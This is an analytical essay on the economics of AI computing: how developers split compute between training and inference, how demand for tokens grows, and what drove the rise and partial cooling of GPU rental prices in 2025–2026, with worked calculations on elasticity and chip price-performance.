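A developer can improve a model's performance by training it with more computation or by letting it use more computation for each answer. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson described this tradeoff in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), before the first reasoning models. They examined techniques such as training a small model for longer, or sampling many answers and choosing among them. Typically, a developer could save about 90% of the training computation by using 10 to 100 times as much computation for each answer. The tradeoff worked best on tasks such as programming, where checking an answer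 is much easier than finding one.

In *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024), Ege Erdil concluded that developers should spend about the same amount on training as on inference if a tenfold increase in training compute makes up for a tenfold cut in compute per answer. When one of the two budgets is much larger, spending more on the smaller one saves more than it costs.

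For example, suppose a developer spends $900 million on training a model and $100 million on running it. It could instead train the model with a third of the computation, for $300 million, and let it compute three times as long on each answer. Running the model would then also cost $300 million. The performance would be the same, but the total would fall from $1 billion to $600 million.

Now suppose customers ask four times as many questions. If the developer changes nothing, running the model costs $1.2 billion and the total is $1.5 billion. If it doubles its spending on training to $600 million, it can halve the computation per answer. Running the model then also costs $600 million, so spending on training and inference has doubled, to a total of $1.2 billion.

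Training and inference compute substitute for each other only while the number and quality of answers stay the same. When usage grows, more training also becomes worthwhile. Reasoning strengthens the link between the two, because a model has to learn to use long chains of thought productively through reinforcement learning, which itself consists largely of inference. The weak point in Erdil's argument is the assumption that training and inference trade off evenly, tenfold for tenfold, because no amount of inference can replace training on a task where longer reasoning stops helping.

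Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that many used considerably less. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that "most" leaves room for larger runs, probably those of Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable.

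A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take one H100 about 94 million hours at 30% of its full speed of 990 trillion operations a second. At $2 an hour, that costs about $190 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, which together could finish the run in a little over three days. Reinforcement learning uses the chips less efficiently, but even at 10% of full speed the run would take about ten days and cost less than $600 million. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and the final training of its typical models can explain only a small part of that.

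### What developers use their computing for

Most of the remainder goes to research and serving customers. The table combines reported figures for OpenAI and Anthropic. "Research and training" includes experiments, unreleased models and the training of released ones.

| Company | Period | Spending on computing | Serving customers | Research and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5.8 billion | 31% | 69% |
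| OpenAI | 2025 | $16.3 billion | About half | About half |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $6.8 billion | 40% | 60% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | Less than a third | Most |

For 2024, Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research computing, the last of which OpenAI spread over several years in its accounts. The total for 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which puts the 2024 total at $6.8 billion, above the $5.8 billion sum of those figures. If half of the 2025 total went to inference, OpenAI's inference spending rose about 4.5-fold in one year, while its spending on research and training roughly doubled.

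Anthropic's figures for 2025 are less direct. Epoch AI inferred the $2.7 billion for inference from Anthropic's revenue and reported 40% gross margin, and took the $4.1 billion for training from a press report. The 2026 figures are better sourced because they come from Anthropic's IPO filing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the $8.9 billion went to serving customers.

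The share of Anthropic's compute spending that went to serving customers therefore seems to have fallen in 2026, even though demand for its models grew rapidly, because research spending grew faster. The amount spent on serving customers still rose. A little under a third of $8.9 billion is close to $3 billion for six months, compared with $2.7 billion for the whole of 2025.

These shares are far below Deloitte's estimate that inference would take two thirds of AI computing in 2026. Many companies outside the five largest developers run models without training any, which can explain part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing.

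AI developers also use a lot of inference for research. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spend most of their research computing on work other than the final training of released models. Researchers test models, generate training data and run reinforcement learning, all of which require a model to produce text. They also use agents to write code and carry out experiments. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026. Anthropic estimated that AI-led research used about 12% of its research computing in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

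Total demand for computing affects the rental market more than how that computing is divided between training and answering users' questions, because a GPU generating practice attempts for reinforcement learning is just as unavailable to other customers as one answering questions. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to 1.7 million. The company planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year.

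### How many tokens people use

Google's 1.2 billion tokens a second come to about 3 quadrillion a month. The newsletter Exponential View estimated the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Epoch AI used both series to estimate that token use grows about tenfold a year.

Usage of 5 billion tokens a second does not suggest a shortage when capacity is up to 20 billion. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because capacity covers only output, while Google's total very likely includes input. If Google's requests had eight input tokens for each output token, Google was generating only about 130 million output tokens a second. It also uses small models for many of these requests, such as the summaries above search results. On this evidence, Epoch AI concluded that the Blackwell GPUs could serve all of the world's tokens with a trillion-weight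 model if requests were short or medium-length.

Demand from programming could exceed what the Blackwell GPUs can supply. Some engineers at Apple were reportedly allowed to use up to $300 worth of tokens a day, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 60 trillion tokens a month work out to about 1 million output tokens a day for each employee, if agents read 25 tokens for every one they write. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers used AI every day. If all of those daily users used tokens at Meta's average rate or Apple's limit, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, the Blackwell GPUs could supply 500 million a second.

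The upper end of this range assumes that every daily user reaches a spending limit that Apple sets for some of its own engineers and uses the cheaper of the two models, so it is not a forecast. The lower end is more useful because it is based on average use at a company that had already adopted agents widely. At that level, programmers alone would occupy about 40% of the Blackwell GPUs if their requests were very long, but only about 3% if they were of medium length. Request length affects the demand for chips at least as much as the number of users does.

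### When cheaper output increases the demand for chips

This growth contrasts with a very rapid fall in the cost of using AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks at different dates. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a doctoral-level science exam, cost 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

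The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by a factor of 75 a year, and the decline slows to a factor of 4.7 a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead estimates a fall by a factor of five to ten a year, and cites earlier estimates from about three to a thousand, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

A lower price does not always mean that a task needs less GPU time. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. When a company cuts that premium, the customer pays less, but the task uses just as much GPU time. The 13-fold figure therefore probably overstates how quickly GPU time per task is falling.

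Efficiency gains are nevertheless large, and some come from better software on the same chips. Quilici and colleagues describe a change that moves DeepSeek V4's KV cache to ordinary memory when the GPU's memory is full, so the chip doesn't have to recompute it. This raised output by 82%. Another change stopped the software from preparing a new program for every text length, which raised output by 27%. A third more than doubled output, but the typical wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

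Whether such gains reduce the demand for GPUs depends on how much more people use AI when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity demanded falls when the price rises by one percent. If the GPU time and the price of a task both fall by a factor g, and the elasticity is e, then the number of tasks grows by a factor of gᵉ. Total GPU time changes by a factor of

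gᵉ ÷ g = gᵉ⁻¹.

When the price per task falls, total GPU time rises if the price elasticity of demand, e, is greater than 1 and falls if e is less than 1. If the price falls 13-fold and e is 1.2, people perform about 22 times as many tasks and use 1.7 times as much GPU time. If e is 0.6, they perform 4.7 times as many tasks and use 64% less GPU time.

A software company might have an agent review only the 1,000 riskiest changes to its code each month if each review costs $1.30, but all 20,000 changes if each costs 10 cents. At the lower price, each review takes a thirteenth of the GPU time, but there are twenty times as many, so total GPU time rises by about half. The same drop in GPU time per answer would reduce the total for a bank whose chatbot answers 100,000 questions a month, because its customers never see what an answer costs and have a limited number of questions about their accounts.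 Even if they asked 150,000 questions a month, the bank would need 88% less GPU time than before.

The bank may not keep the saving, though. It could switch from a chatbot that immediately writes a 500-token answer to a model that reasons for 30,000 tokens first, which would take about 60 times as much GPU time. Even after a 13-fold gain in efficiency, each answer would need more than four times as much GPU time as the old chatbot did. The 13-fold figure is for a fixed level of performance, and many customers use cheaper computing to get better performance.

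Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the result as a Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal use. Total spending has risen while the cost of computing has fallen, but this alone does not show that the elasticity is above 1. Models became much more capable over the same period, and more people learned to use them, so demand would have grown even at constant prices. The tenfold growth in tokens does not show it either, for the same reason, and part of that growth comes from agents resending the same text.

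In the short run, the effect of efficiency gains on GPU rents also depends on whether customers are already waiting for capacity. In spring 2026, Anthropic lowered its usage limits at busy times and encouraged customers to work at other hours. A provider in that position can use an efficiency gain to serve the demand it has been turning away, so it still needs all its GPUs. The gain can leave a provider with spare GPUs only if it has no such backlog, and those spare GPUs would put downward pressure on rents.

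If demand continues to outgrow supply, Epoch AI expects everyday questions to move to smaller models, which use little GPU time and soon become as capable as today's best models. The largest models would go mainly to customers such as programmers, who earn enough from the output to pay a high price for it.

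## What moved rents in 2025 and 2026: demand, memory costs or credit

The rent on a one-year H100 contract fell for most of 2025, then rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, although the H100 was an old chip by then and much faster Blackwell GPUs were arriving in large numbers. At about the same time, programmers took up agents, investors put a lot of money into new AI labs, and memory became far more expensive. Later in 2026, lenders grew more cautious about GPUs. Each of these could raise rents, but in different months and for different customers.

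### How far rents have to move

Suppose that customers want Q GPU-hours when the rent is P:

Q = A × P^(−e)

Here A is the size of demand, the number of GPU-hours that customers would take at a rent of $1, and e is the elasticity of demand. The elasticity now refers to the rent of a GPU-hour, not to the price of a task. The supply is the installed stock S, all the GPUs that are powered and able to work. Adding to it takes months, so in the short run the rent has to move until customers want exactly the GPUs that exist. Setting Q equal to S gives

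P = (A ÷ S)^(1/e)

If demand grows by 60% and the stock by 35%, demand per GPU rises by 18.5%. Rent rises by more than that, because it has to rise until enough customers decide not to rent. The table shows the increase for two illustrative elasticities.

| Growth of demand and stock | Change in rent, e = 0.8 | Change in rent, e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand +60%, stock +35% | +24% | +53% |
| Demand +60%, stock +30% | +30% | +68% |
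| Demand +35%, stock +60% | −19% | −35% |

The formula can also be used to calculate how much demand must have outgrown the stock to produce an observed price change. For H100 rents to rise 38%, demand had to outgrow the stock by 29% if e was 0.8, or by 14% if e was 0.4.

SemiAnalysis argued in April 2026 that demand was "relatively inelastic (for now)". It was paying about $5 per million tokens for its own AI tools and thought such tools could return five to ten times their cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. That reasoning fits customers with such high returns, but elasticity depends on the customers who barely break even, and they would leave after a much smaller increase.

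The same formula applies to the earlier fall in rents. The market research firm TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, reports that hyperscalers hardly changed their prices in 2025, while new, smaller providers undercut them and pulled the average down. Demand for AI grew throughout 2025, so the falling rents suggest that the supply of GPUs for rent grew faster.

### Why long contracts make rents jump

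Customers hold most GPUs on contracts, so only the rest are open to new customers, but the model assumes that the rent on every GPU can change at any time. If 80 of 100 GPUs are under contract and new customers want five more, that is 5% of the stock but 25% of the 20 GPUs on the open market. The rent there rises by 32% at an elasticity of 0.8, or by 75% at 0.4. If all 100 GPUs were open, it would rise by 6% or 13%, respectively.

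Conversely, if the holders of long contracts return five GPUs, the open pool grows by a quarter and its rent falls by 24% or 43%. A small change in one large tenant's plans can therefore move the market price considerably, even if total computing use hardly changes.

The 80% is an assumption, but contracts of six months or longer do make up most of the market, according to SemiAnalysis. By April 2026, customers had also booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September, so new GPUs brought no immediate relief to other buyers. It is less clear how binding these contracts are. *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (Zitron, 2026) cites Anthropic's IPO filing, which lists more than $895 billion of commitments, including more than $435 billion that cannot be cancelled. Not all of this is GPU rent, but the figures suggest that about half of the capacity that looks committed could, under some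 conditions, return to the market.

### Queues and usage limits

Token prices respond to a shortage even less than posted GPU rents do. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (Zhu, 2026) describes how AI providers fix their prices and ration access with rate limits and queues. Providers sell batch work, which they may finish any time within a day, at half the standard price. On one large service that passes requests to many models, the median batch price on 31 October 2026 was exactly half the standard price, and the median priority price was exactly double. Providers don't change these ratios when their GPUs are busy.

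Zhu calculates that half price is about right when a provider has idle GPUs. When it has none, half-price work takes up capacity that another customer would pay more for. In a simulated week on 512 chips, a system that adjusted prices and moved chips between models earned 7.4% more than one that always sold at half price.

Fixed token prices affect GPU rents in two ways. Users have little reason to avoid busy hours, so a provider has to rent enough GPUs for the peak. On one marketplace, the busiest hour of the day had 2.6 times the traffic of the quietest. A provider with just enough GPUs for that peak would use 69% of them on average, so it would be renting about 45% more than its average load requires. Users also don't notice when GPU rents rise, so their demand falls only when the provider raises token prices or limits usage. This makes demand for GPUs less elastic in the short run.

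GPU providers also ration capacity. *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*, by gmays, summarises a spring 2026 article reporting that CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. Under those terms, a start-up that wanted a GPU for only a year could no longer rent one from CoreWeave. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of "tough trades" between projects because the company was short of computing capacity.

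### Four explanations and their predictions

All four explanations predict higher rents, so the rise alone is not evidence for one over another. They differ on when rents should have risen and what else should have happened.

| Explanation | When rents should rise | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and inference | As token use grows | AI companies' revenue grows, and users run into limits |
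| Training and newly funded labs | After funding rounds | Labs seek large clusters and pay in advance, even if token revenue is weak |
| Dearer memory and servers | Months after server prices rise | Neoclouds delay or cancel new clusters |
| Tighter credit | Months after lenders cut back | Neoclouds without strong backers stop expanding |

### Agents and inference

Growing inference demand best fits the timing of the rent increases. SemiAnalysis observed that demand for H100s held firm and often strengthened in late 2025, when companies were rapidly adopting open-weight models. Customers took most of the remaining spare capacity in January and February 2026. The hourly rent for an H100 on a one-year contract passed $2 by late January and rose another 15–20% by the second half of February. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to more than $25 billion,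 largely because of its programming agent. Image and video generators such as Nano Banana and Seedance also added to demand.

Revenue is good evidence here because customers were paying for the output, but serving them may not have taken up most of the extra GPUs. Anthropic spent most of its computing budget in the first half of 2026 on research, so the explanation is more plausible if it includes developers' own use of their models.

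Companies that only sell inference don't seem to be the ones bidding up rents. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported in November 2026 that start-ups that lease GPUs and resell the output were finding it harder to get enough GPUs. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) write in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* that such companies refuse to sign leases longer than a year and would rather do without the GPUs. They had demand from customers, but other renters were offering terms they would not match.

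A popular version of the inference explanation links jumps in rents to new model releases. On Ornn's index, the B200's rent rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 about six weeks later, and every major release since September 2025 came before or during a jump. Releases could plausibly cause these jumps. Zhu notes that a release can sharply raise demand for a model within hours, and models that accept longer texts need the extra memory of a Blackwell GPU.

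The correlation is still weak evidence because releases are so frequent. Suppose there were ten major releases in the 34 weeks from September to late April, and any jump in the two weeks after a release counts as a match. Those two-week periods could cover 20 of the 34 weeks, so a jump on a random date would match 59% of the time. Five such jumps would all match by chance about 7% of the time, and more often if jumps slightly before a release also counted.

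Memory prices were also rising in those weeks, and the supply of B200s was uneven. The gap between B200 and H200 rents had narrowed to $0.28 in November 2025, when many B200s arrived, and widened to $1.80 by April. The largest developers also run new models mostly on GPUs reserved long before, and they may choose to release a model when they have enough of them. A better test would compare the weeks after every release, including the uneventful ones, with all other weeks. It would also include older chips that cannot run the new model well, such as the A100. If A100 rents rose just as much, the release would be an unlikely cause.

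### Newly funded labs

Investors' money can raise rents even when the renters sell no tokens. SemiAnalysis lists the capital raised by OpenAI, Anthropic and newer labs among the causes of the shortage. According to Nishball and colleagues, venture-backed start-ups want large clusters on short contracts so that they can train a model quickly, raise more money and rent again. In July 2026, only a few neoclouds still offered one-year contracts, and some demanded up to the full rent in advance. Full prepayment can cover the neocloud's entire cost of building the cluster.

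A company that has just raised a few hundred million dollars can pay a year's rent in advance, which a company that relies on monthly token sales can hardly do. The terms of these contracts therefore fit the funding explanation well, as does the large share of leading developers' spending that goes to research.

This explanation is harder to separate from agents and inference than the table implies. Investors funded new labs partly because Anthropic's revenue was growing so quickly. Strong agent sales could therefore raise rents in two ways, since the seller needs GPUs to serve its customers and competitors rent GPUs to develop similar products. The price record cannot show how much of the rise came from each.

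### Dearer memory and servers

Memory prices had been climbing for several quarters when they jumped in January 2026. SemiAnalysis expected first-quarter contract prices for two common types of memory to be well above their level a year earlier, at about four times for LPDDR5 and five times for DDR5. AI servers contain a lot of this memory in addition to the HBM on the GPUs. Server makers raised their prices by much more than their memory costs had risen, to protect their margins against further increases. This reduced the expected returns on new clusters, and some operators delayed or abandoned them.

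Higher server prices raise rents by slowing growth in the stock of GPUs. They did not make an existing H100 more expensive to run. In the table of illustrative cases, cutting that growth from 35% to 30% raises the rent increase from 24% to 30% in one comparison and from 53% to 68% in another. Higher server prices may also persuade some companies to rent GPUs they would otherwise have bought.

The timing suggests that memory costs were not the main cause of the first increase. H100 demand was already firm in late 2025, before the jump. In April, customers ordering new Blackwell capacity had to wait until June or July. If the wait was similar in January, a cluster abandoned that month would not have been ready before spring anyway, so its absence cannot explain why GPUs sold out in January and February. At most, memory costs could have led operators to delay some clusters that were almost complete,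 or to hold out for higher rents because they expected less competition. The delays better explain the continued rise in spring, but nobody can say how large the effect was without a count of the delayed clusters.

AI demand also contributed to high memory costs, because AI companies were buying so much memory. SemiAnalysis describes a loop in which neoclouds respond to rising rents by ordering hardware before it becomes more expensive, and those orders raise hardware prices again.

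### Credit

A neocloud borrows most of the money for its GPUs. Nishball and colleagues report that lenders typically put up 70–80% of a cluster's value if a hyperscaler or another company with a strong credit rating has agreed to pay the rent. CoreWeave paid 5.9% on a loan backed by a contract with Meta, when its ordinary five-year bonds yielded about 10%.

The number of GPUs a neocloud can buy depends heavily on the share of the price that lenders cover. With $100 million of its own money, it can buy $500 million of equipment if lenders cover 80%, but only $200 million, or 60% fewer GPUs, if they cover 50%. The interest rate has a smaller effect. Nishball and colleagues calculate that raising a neocloud's cost of funding from 5.62% to 10% cuts its pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. Rents would have to be about 11% higher to restore the old margin, much less than the 38% rise in the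 H100's rent.

Credit tightened too late to have started that rise. Nishball and colleagues identify data centre space as the main limit on growth in 2025, chip production in early 2026, and financing only from the middle of that year. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* described growing scepticism among investors when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in September. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) describes the market for risky bonds as shut in late October. The neocloud Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi instead. By early November, buyers of CoreWeave's ordinary bonds wanted yields of 15–16%, while 96% of its existing debt cost about 7%, according to Rike and Buchanan's *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (2026). A cluster that lost its funding in October would have reached the market some months later, so most of the effect on supply would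 come in 2027.

Lenders had also influenced rents earlier, by wanting neoclouds to have five-year contracts with creditworthy customers. Neoclouds signed those contracts and had few GPUs left for anyone else. This kept the open market small, so the extra demand of early 2026 could push rents up further. Of the ways credit could have contributed to the spring increase, this one fits the dates.

Nvidia has tried to change the lenders' habits by guaranteeing neoclouds a minimum income for six years. In an example from Nishball and colleagues, a neocloud rents out a GB300 for $6.75 an hour in the first year, with $3.68 guaranteed. It gives Nvidia 40% of the $3.07 above the guarantee, or $1.23, and keeps $5.52. If it finds no customers, Nvidia rents the GPU at the guaranteed price. The neocloud then earns little or nothing but can still repay its loan, so a bank can lend without a five-year customer.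 According to *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, Nvidia has committed up to $118 billion to supporting data centre customers and has promised to buy up to $32 billion of computing from some neoclouds if they cannot earn enough. Such guarantees should bring more short contracts to the market, which would make rents less volatile, but they leave Nvidia with much of the loss if rents collapse.

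Tighter credit can also lower rents. Labs that cannot raise money rent fewer GPUs, and a neocloud with a loan payment due may accept almost any price for an idle GPU. Banks want a project's cash income to be at least 1.3 times its debt payments, so when weaker rents cut expected income by a fifth, the largest loan the project can support also falls by a fifth.

### SpaceX's price cut and the returned H200s

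On 24 November 2026, SemiAnalysis told its institutional clients that it saw "signs of a broader pricing cooldown". Its main example was SpaceX, which now owns the data centres that Elon Musk's xAI built and rents much of their capacity to Anthropic and Google. According to a report by the Chinese news agency Cailianshe, republished as *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), SpaceX had cut the rent for small Blackwell clusters from $15.00–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12, roughly what its largest customers paid. Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was offering them to others from early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour.

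*SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), in Taiwan's 自由時報, and Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, reported the same figures. Both reports trace back to the SemiAnalysis note, so they are not independent evidence. SemiAnalysis knows the market well, but Musk disputed its account of Anthropic's plans.

SpaceX cut its price by up to 35%, but it had been charging far more than the market. The new price was still not low, since Ornn's index stood at $9.07 for the B200 and $10.87 for the B300 in the week of the note. Small customers had been paying a premium because they could not find GPUs elsewhere, and the loss of that premium shows that GPUs had become easier to find. SemiAnalysis still expected new Blackwell clusters to be profitable, since it assumes a rent of about $12 for a GB300 in its model.

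SpaceX also had its own reasons to cut rents early. Its contracts are mostly short, and according to Parekh, either side can end them on 90 days' notice. It expects a large delivery of Nvidia's next chips in 2027. SpaceX therefore has more reason to worry about idle machines than a neocloud with five-year contracts does.

The H200s are a small part of what Anthropic rents. At $5 an hour each, 50,000 of them bring in about $183 million a month. IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) reports that Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December, about 17 times as much. Giving up old chips while paying for many newer ones doesn't mean Anthropic needs less computing. The larger risk to SpaceX is losing the rest of the agreement. Anthropic's executives told analysts in November that it would not continue beyond the middle of 2027. Musk replied that Anthropic had told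 him it would very probably keep renting and wanted much more, and that Google did too. Both sides may have been negotiating in public.

The 50,000 H200s matter more to the open market than their share of Anthropic's computing suggests, because they move from a locked contract to being available to any renter. The asking price was 23% below Ornn's price of $6.53 for an H200 that week. Part of that discount is normal for a large cluster, and part reflects delivery some months later, so not all of it reflects an expectation that rents will fall.

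### Subletting and the remote-access rule

On 3 December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported, citing brokers, that AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out spare servers. McKay (2026), in *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*, adds that one of these start-ups is well known and earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business. This resembles 2024, when start-ups with unused H100 time undercut the providers they had rented from.

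But renters also sublet GPUs during the severe shortage of spring 2026, because other companies would pay so much for a few. A lab that trains a model for two months and then analyses it for one has spare capacity in any market. Subletting indicates a surplus only if developers have to accept less than they pay themselves. McKay says they hope to cover losses, which suggests a surplus, but neither report gives the rents.

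A new American rule added to the supply by stopping Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips through data centres in Southeast Asia. Some of those chips will now go to the United States or be offered to other customers. The head of General Compute, a neocloud, estimated that about one gigawatt of computing might return to the market, which he considered a lot but not enough to cause an extraordinary glut. At SemiAnalysis's ratio of 24,000 GB300s to 50 megawatts, one gigawatt is about 480,000 GPUs. For comparison, JPMorgan expected suppliers to ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026, up from 10.1 million in 2025.

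Those 480,000 GPUs would be less than 2% of two years' shipments. If only a fifth of the shipped chips were on the open market, the 480,000 would be about 9% of that market, enough to lower rents by 10% at an elasticity of 0.8. This is a crude estimate, because the shipment total includes chips that Google and Amazon make for their own clouds, and some of the returning GPUs will go straight into long contracts. Still, it shows how a rule that hardly changes the world's stock of GPUs could cause a visible dip in rents.

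### What the index makers replied

Ornn's head of markets told TechCrunch that on-demand rents had a slight, one-off dip when the remote-access rule took effect. Silicon Data's head of research found no sign of weaker demand in the company's prices or in conversations with others in the industry, including its own subsidiary that brokers computing. Both companies earn money from an active rental market, but they also publish prices that can be used to check their claims.

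Whether rents were falling depends mostly on the starting date. Ornn's B200 index fell 8.8% between its peak on 8 November and the week of the SemiAnalysis note. The H200 fell 16% from its peak on 11 November, and the B300 fell 24% from mid-October. But the B200's early December rent of $8.92, which Сизов reports, was 40% higher than three months before. SemiAnalysis's series rose 20% over the same three months. The B200's fall of about a tenth after such an increase is a correction, and a few weeks of data are not enough to tell whether it will continue.

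The indexes draw mostly on data from neoclouds, so they largely miss the hyperscalers' long contracts. McKay cites a report by The Information that rents on multi-year contracts had fallen considerably. The report and the indexes can both be right, because the price of a three-year contract reflects expected rents in 2028 and 2029 as well as today's, and so can fall while short-term rents hold steady. The Information also reported unsold servers, but these don't add to the installed stock until they have a site with power.

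### Cheaper tokens, dearer GPUs

According to Ornn's data, reported by SpaceX资讯, the B200's rent rose by 48% between late August and late November 2026, while the average price of Anthropic's tokens fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Phillips concludes that the AI industry's costs exceed what it can charge, and that the gap is growing.

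The size of the squeeze depends on how many tokens a GPU produces. The index figures imply a B200 rent of about $6.13 an hour in late August. At $1.46 per million tokens, a company had to sell 4.2 million tokens an hour per GPU to cover the rent. At a rent of $9.07 and a price of $0.75, it had to sell 12.1 million. Output per GPU therefore had to rise 2.9-fold in three months to keep rent at the same share of revenue. Software improvements can raise output that much for some models, but it would be surprising if every provider achieved this so quickly.

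However, Anthropic doesn't pay these rents for most of its computing, because it has long contracts and also uses Google's and Amazon's chips. The average token price can fall without any price cut if customers switch to smaller models or if agents resend more text at the discounted price for stored input. The comparison describes the bleak position of a small company that rents B200s by the hour and has to match Anthropic's prices.

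Business spending had slowed as well. Ramp, which handles company expenses, has data on what tens of thousands of American firms pay OpenAI and Anthropic. These firms' spending on tokens rose by 42% in July, by 1.5% in August and September combined, and by 1.65% in October. Usage grew only just enough to offset falling token prices. Eric Glyman, Ramp's co-chief executive, explained that much office work doesn't need a cleverer model, so further price cuts bring in little new demand. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian told Phillips that the heaviest users were slowing down the most. Spending then recovered, and in the week to 15 November it was 12% higher than a month earlier, with usage up 27% and prices down 11%.

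If nothing else had changed between August and October, flat spending would imply that the price elasticity of demand for tokens was about 1. Since AI was probably also gaining users, the elasticity may have been below 1, in which case efficiency gains would reduce the GPU time these customers need. However, Ramp's figures exclude consumers, and they no longer count firms that replace Claude with an open model, even though those firms still use GPUs.

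Demand from paying customers alone doesn't easily explain why rents would rise while token revenue stalls. Labs renting GPUs for research with investors' money would explain it better. Their demand depends on the next funding round rather than on current token prices. McKay cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was struggling to complete its latest round, even after lowering the target from $30 billion to $20 billion.

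## What a new chip generation does to the rent of older chips

A new chip generation can move the rent of older chips and the price of a unit of computing in opposite directions. Suppose an H100 produces a million tokens an hour and rents for $2, and a new chip produces four million and rents for $6. Customers who can get the new chip pay $1.50 per million tokens, a quarter less than before. If there are too few new chips, the other customers still compete for H100s and may push the rent of an H100 up to $2.50.

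### The parity rule

A customer who can use either chip compares the rent per unit of work. Throughput is the amount of work a chip does in an hour, so the two chips are equally good value when

old rent ÷ old throughput = new rent ÷ new throughput.

Rearranged, this gives the parity rule:

old rent ÷ new rent = old throughput ÷ new throughput.

In late November 2026, Silicon Data put the rent of an H100 at $3.08 an hour and that of a B200 at $7.21. At those rents, the two chips cost the same per unit of work if the B200 is 2.34 times as fast. For work that the B200 does three times as fast, the H100 would have to rent for $2.40 to match it, so a customer paying $3.08 pays 28% more than the same work would cost on a B200. For work that the B200 does only twice as fast, the H100 is cheaper at any rent below $3.61.

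The rule assumes that the customer can rent both chips on contracts of the same length and can move its software between them at no cost. It also assumes that the model fits on the older chip.

### How much faster the new chips are

The speed ratio varies widely between workloads. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) cites Nvidia's training results in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. *Blackwell Dominates*, by the GPU rental company CloudRift, compares eight-GPU machines serving three open-weight models with 8,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens. The table applies the parity rule to these ratios, using the B200's rent of $7.21.

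| Work | Speed of B200 relative to H100 | Parity rent of H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 175B | About 2 | $3.61 |
| Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B | 2.2 | $3.28 |
| Serving Qwen3-Coder 480B | 2.76 | $2.61 |
| Serving GLM-4.6 | 2.84 | $2.54 |
| Serving GLM-4.5-Air | 3.79 | $1.90 |

At $3.08, the H100 was the better value for both training jobs and the worse value for all three serving jobs. SemiAnalysis has likewise observed that H100s can offer the best price-performance for training. Much of the difference in serving comes from memory. In CloudRift's tests, the H200 was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as the H100, although the two chips have the same arithmetic speed.

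Blackwell chips in racks of 72 can have a far larger advantage. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, found that a GB200 in such a rack produced up to 55 times as many tokens as an H100 when each user received 75 tokens a second. Even if the GB200 rented for $10 an hour, an H100 would have to rent for 18 cents an hour to match the GB200's cost per token for this work.

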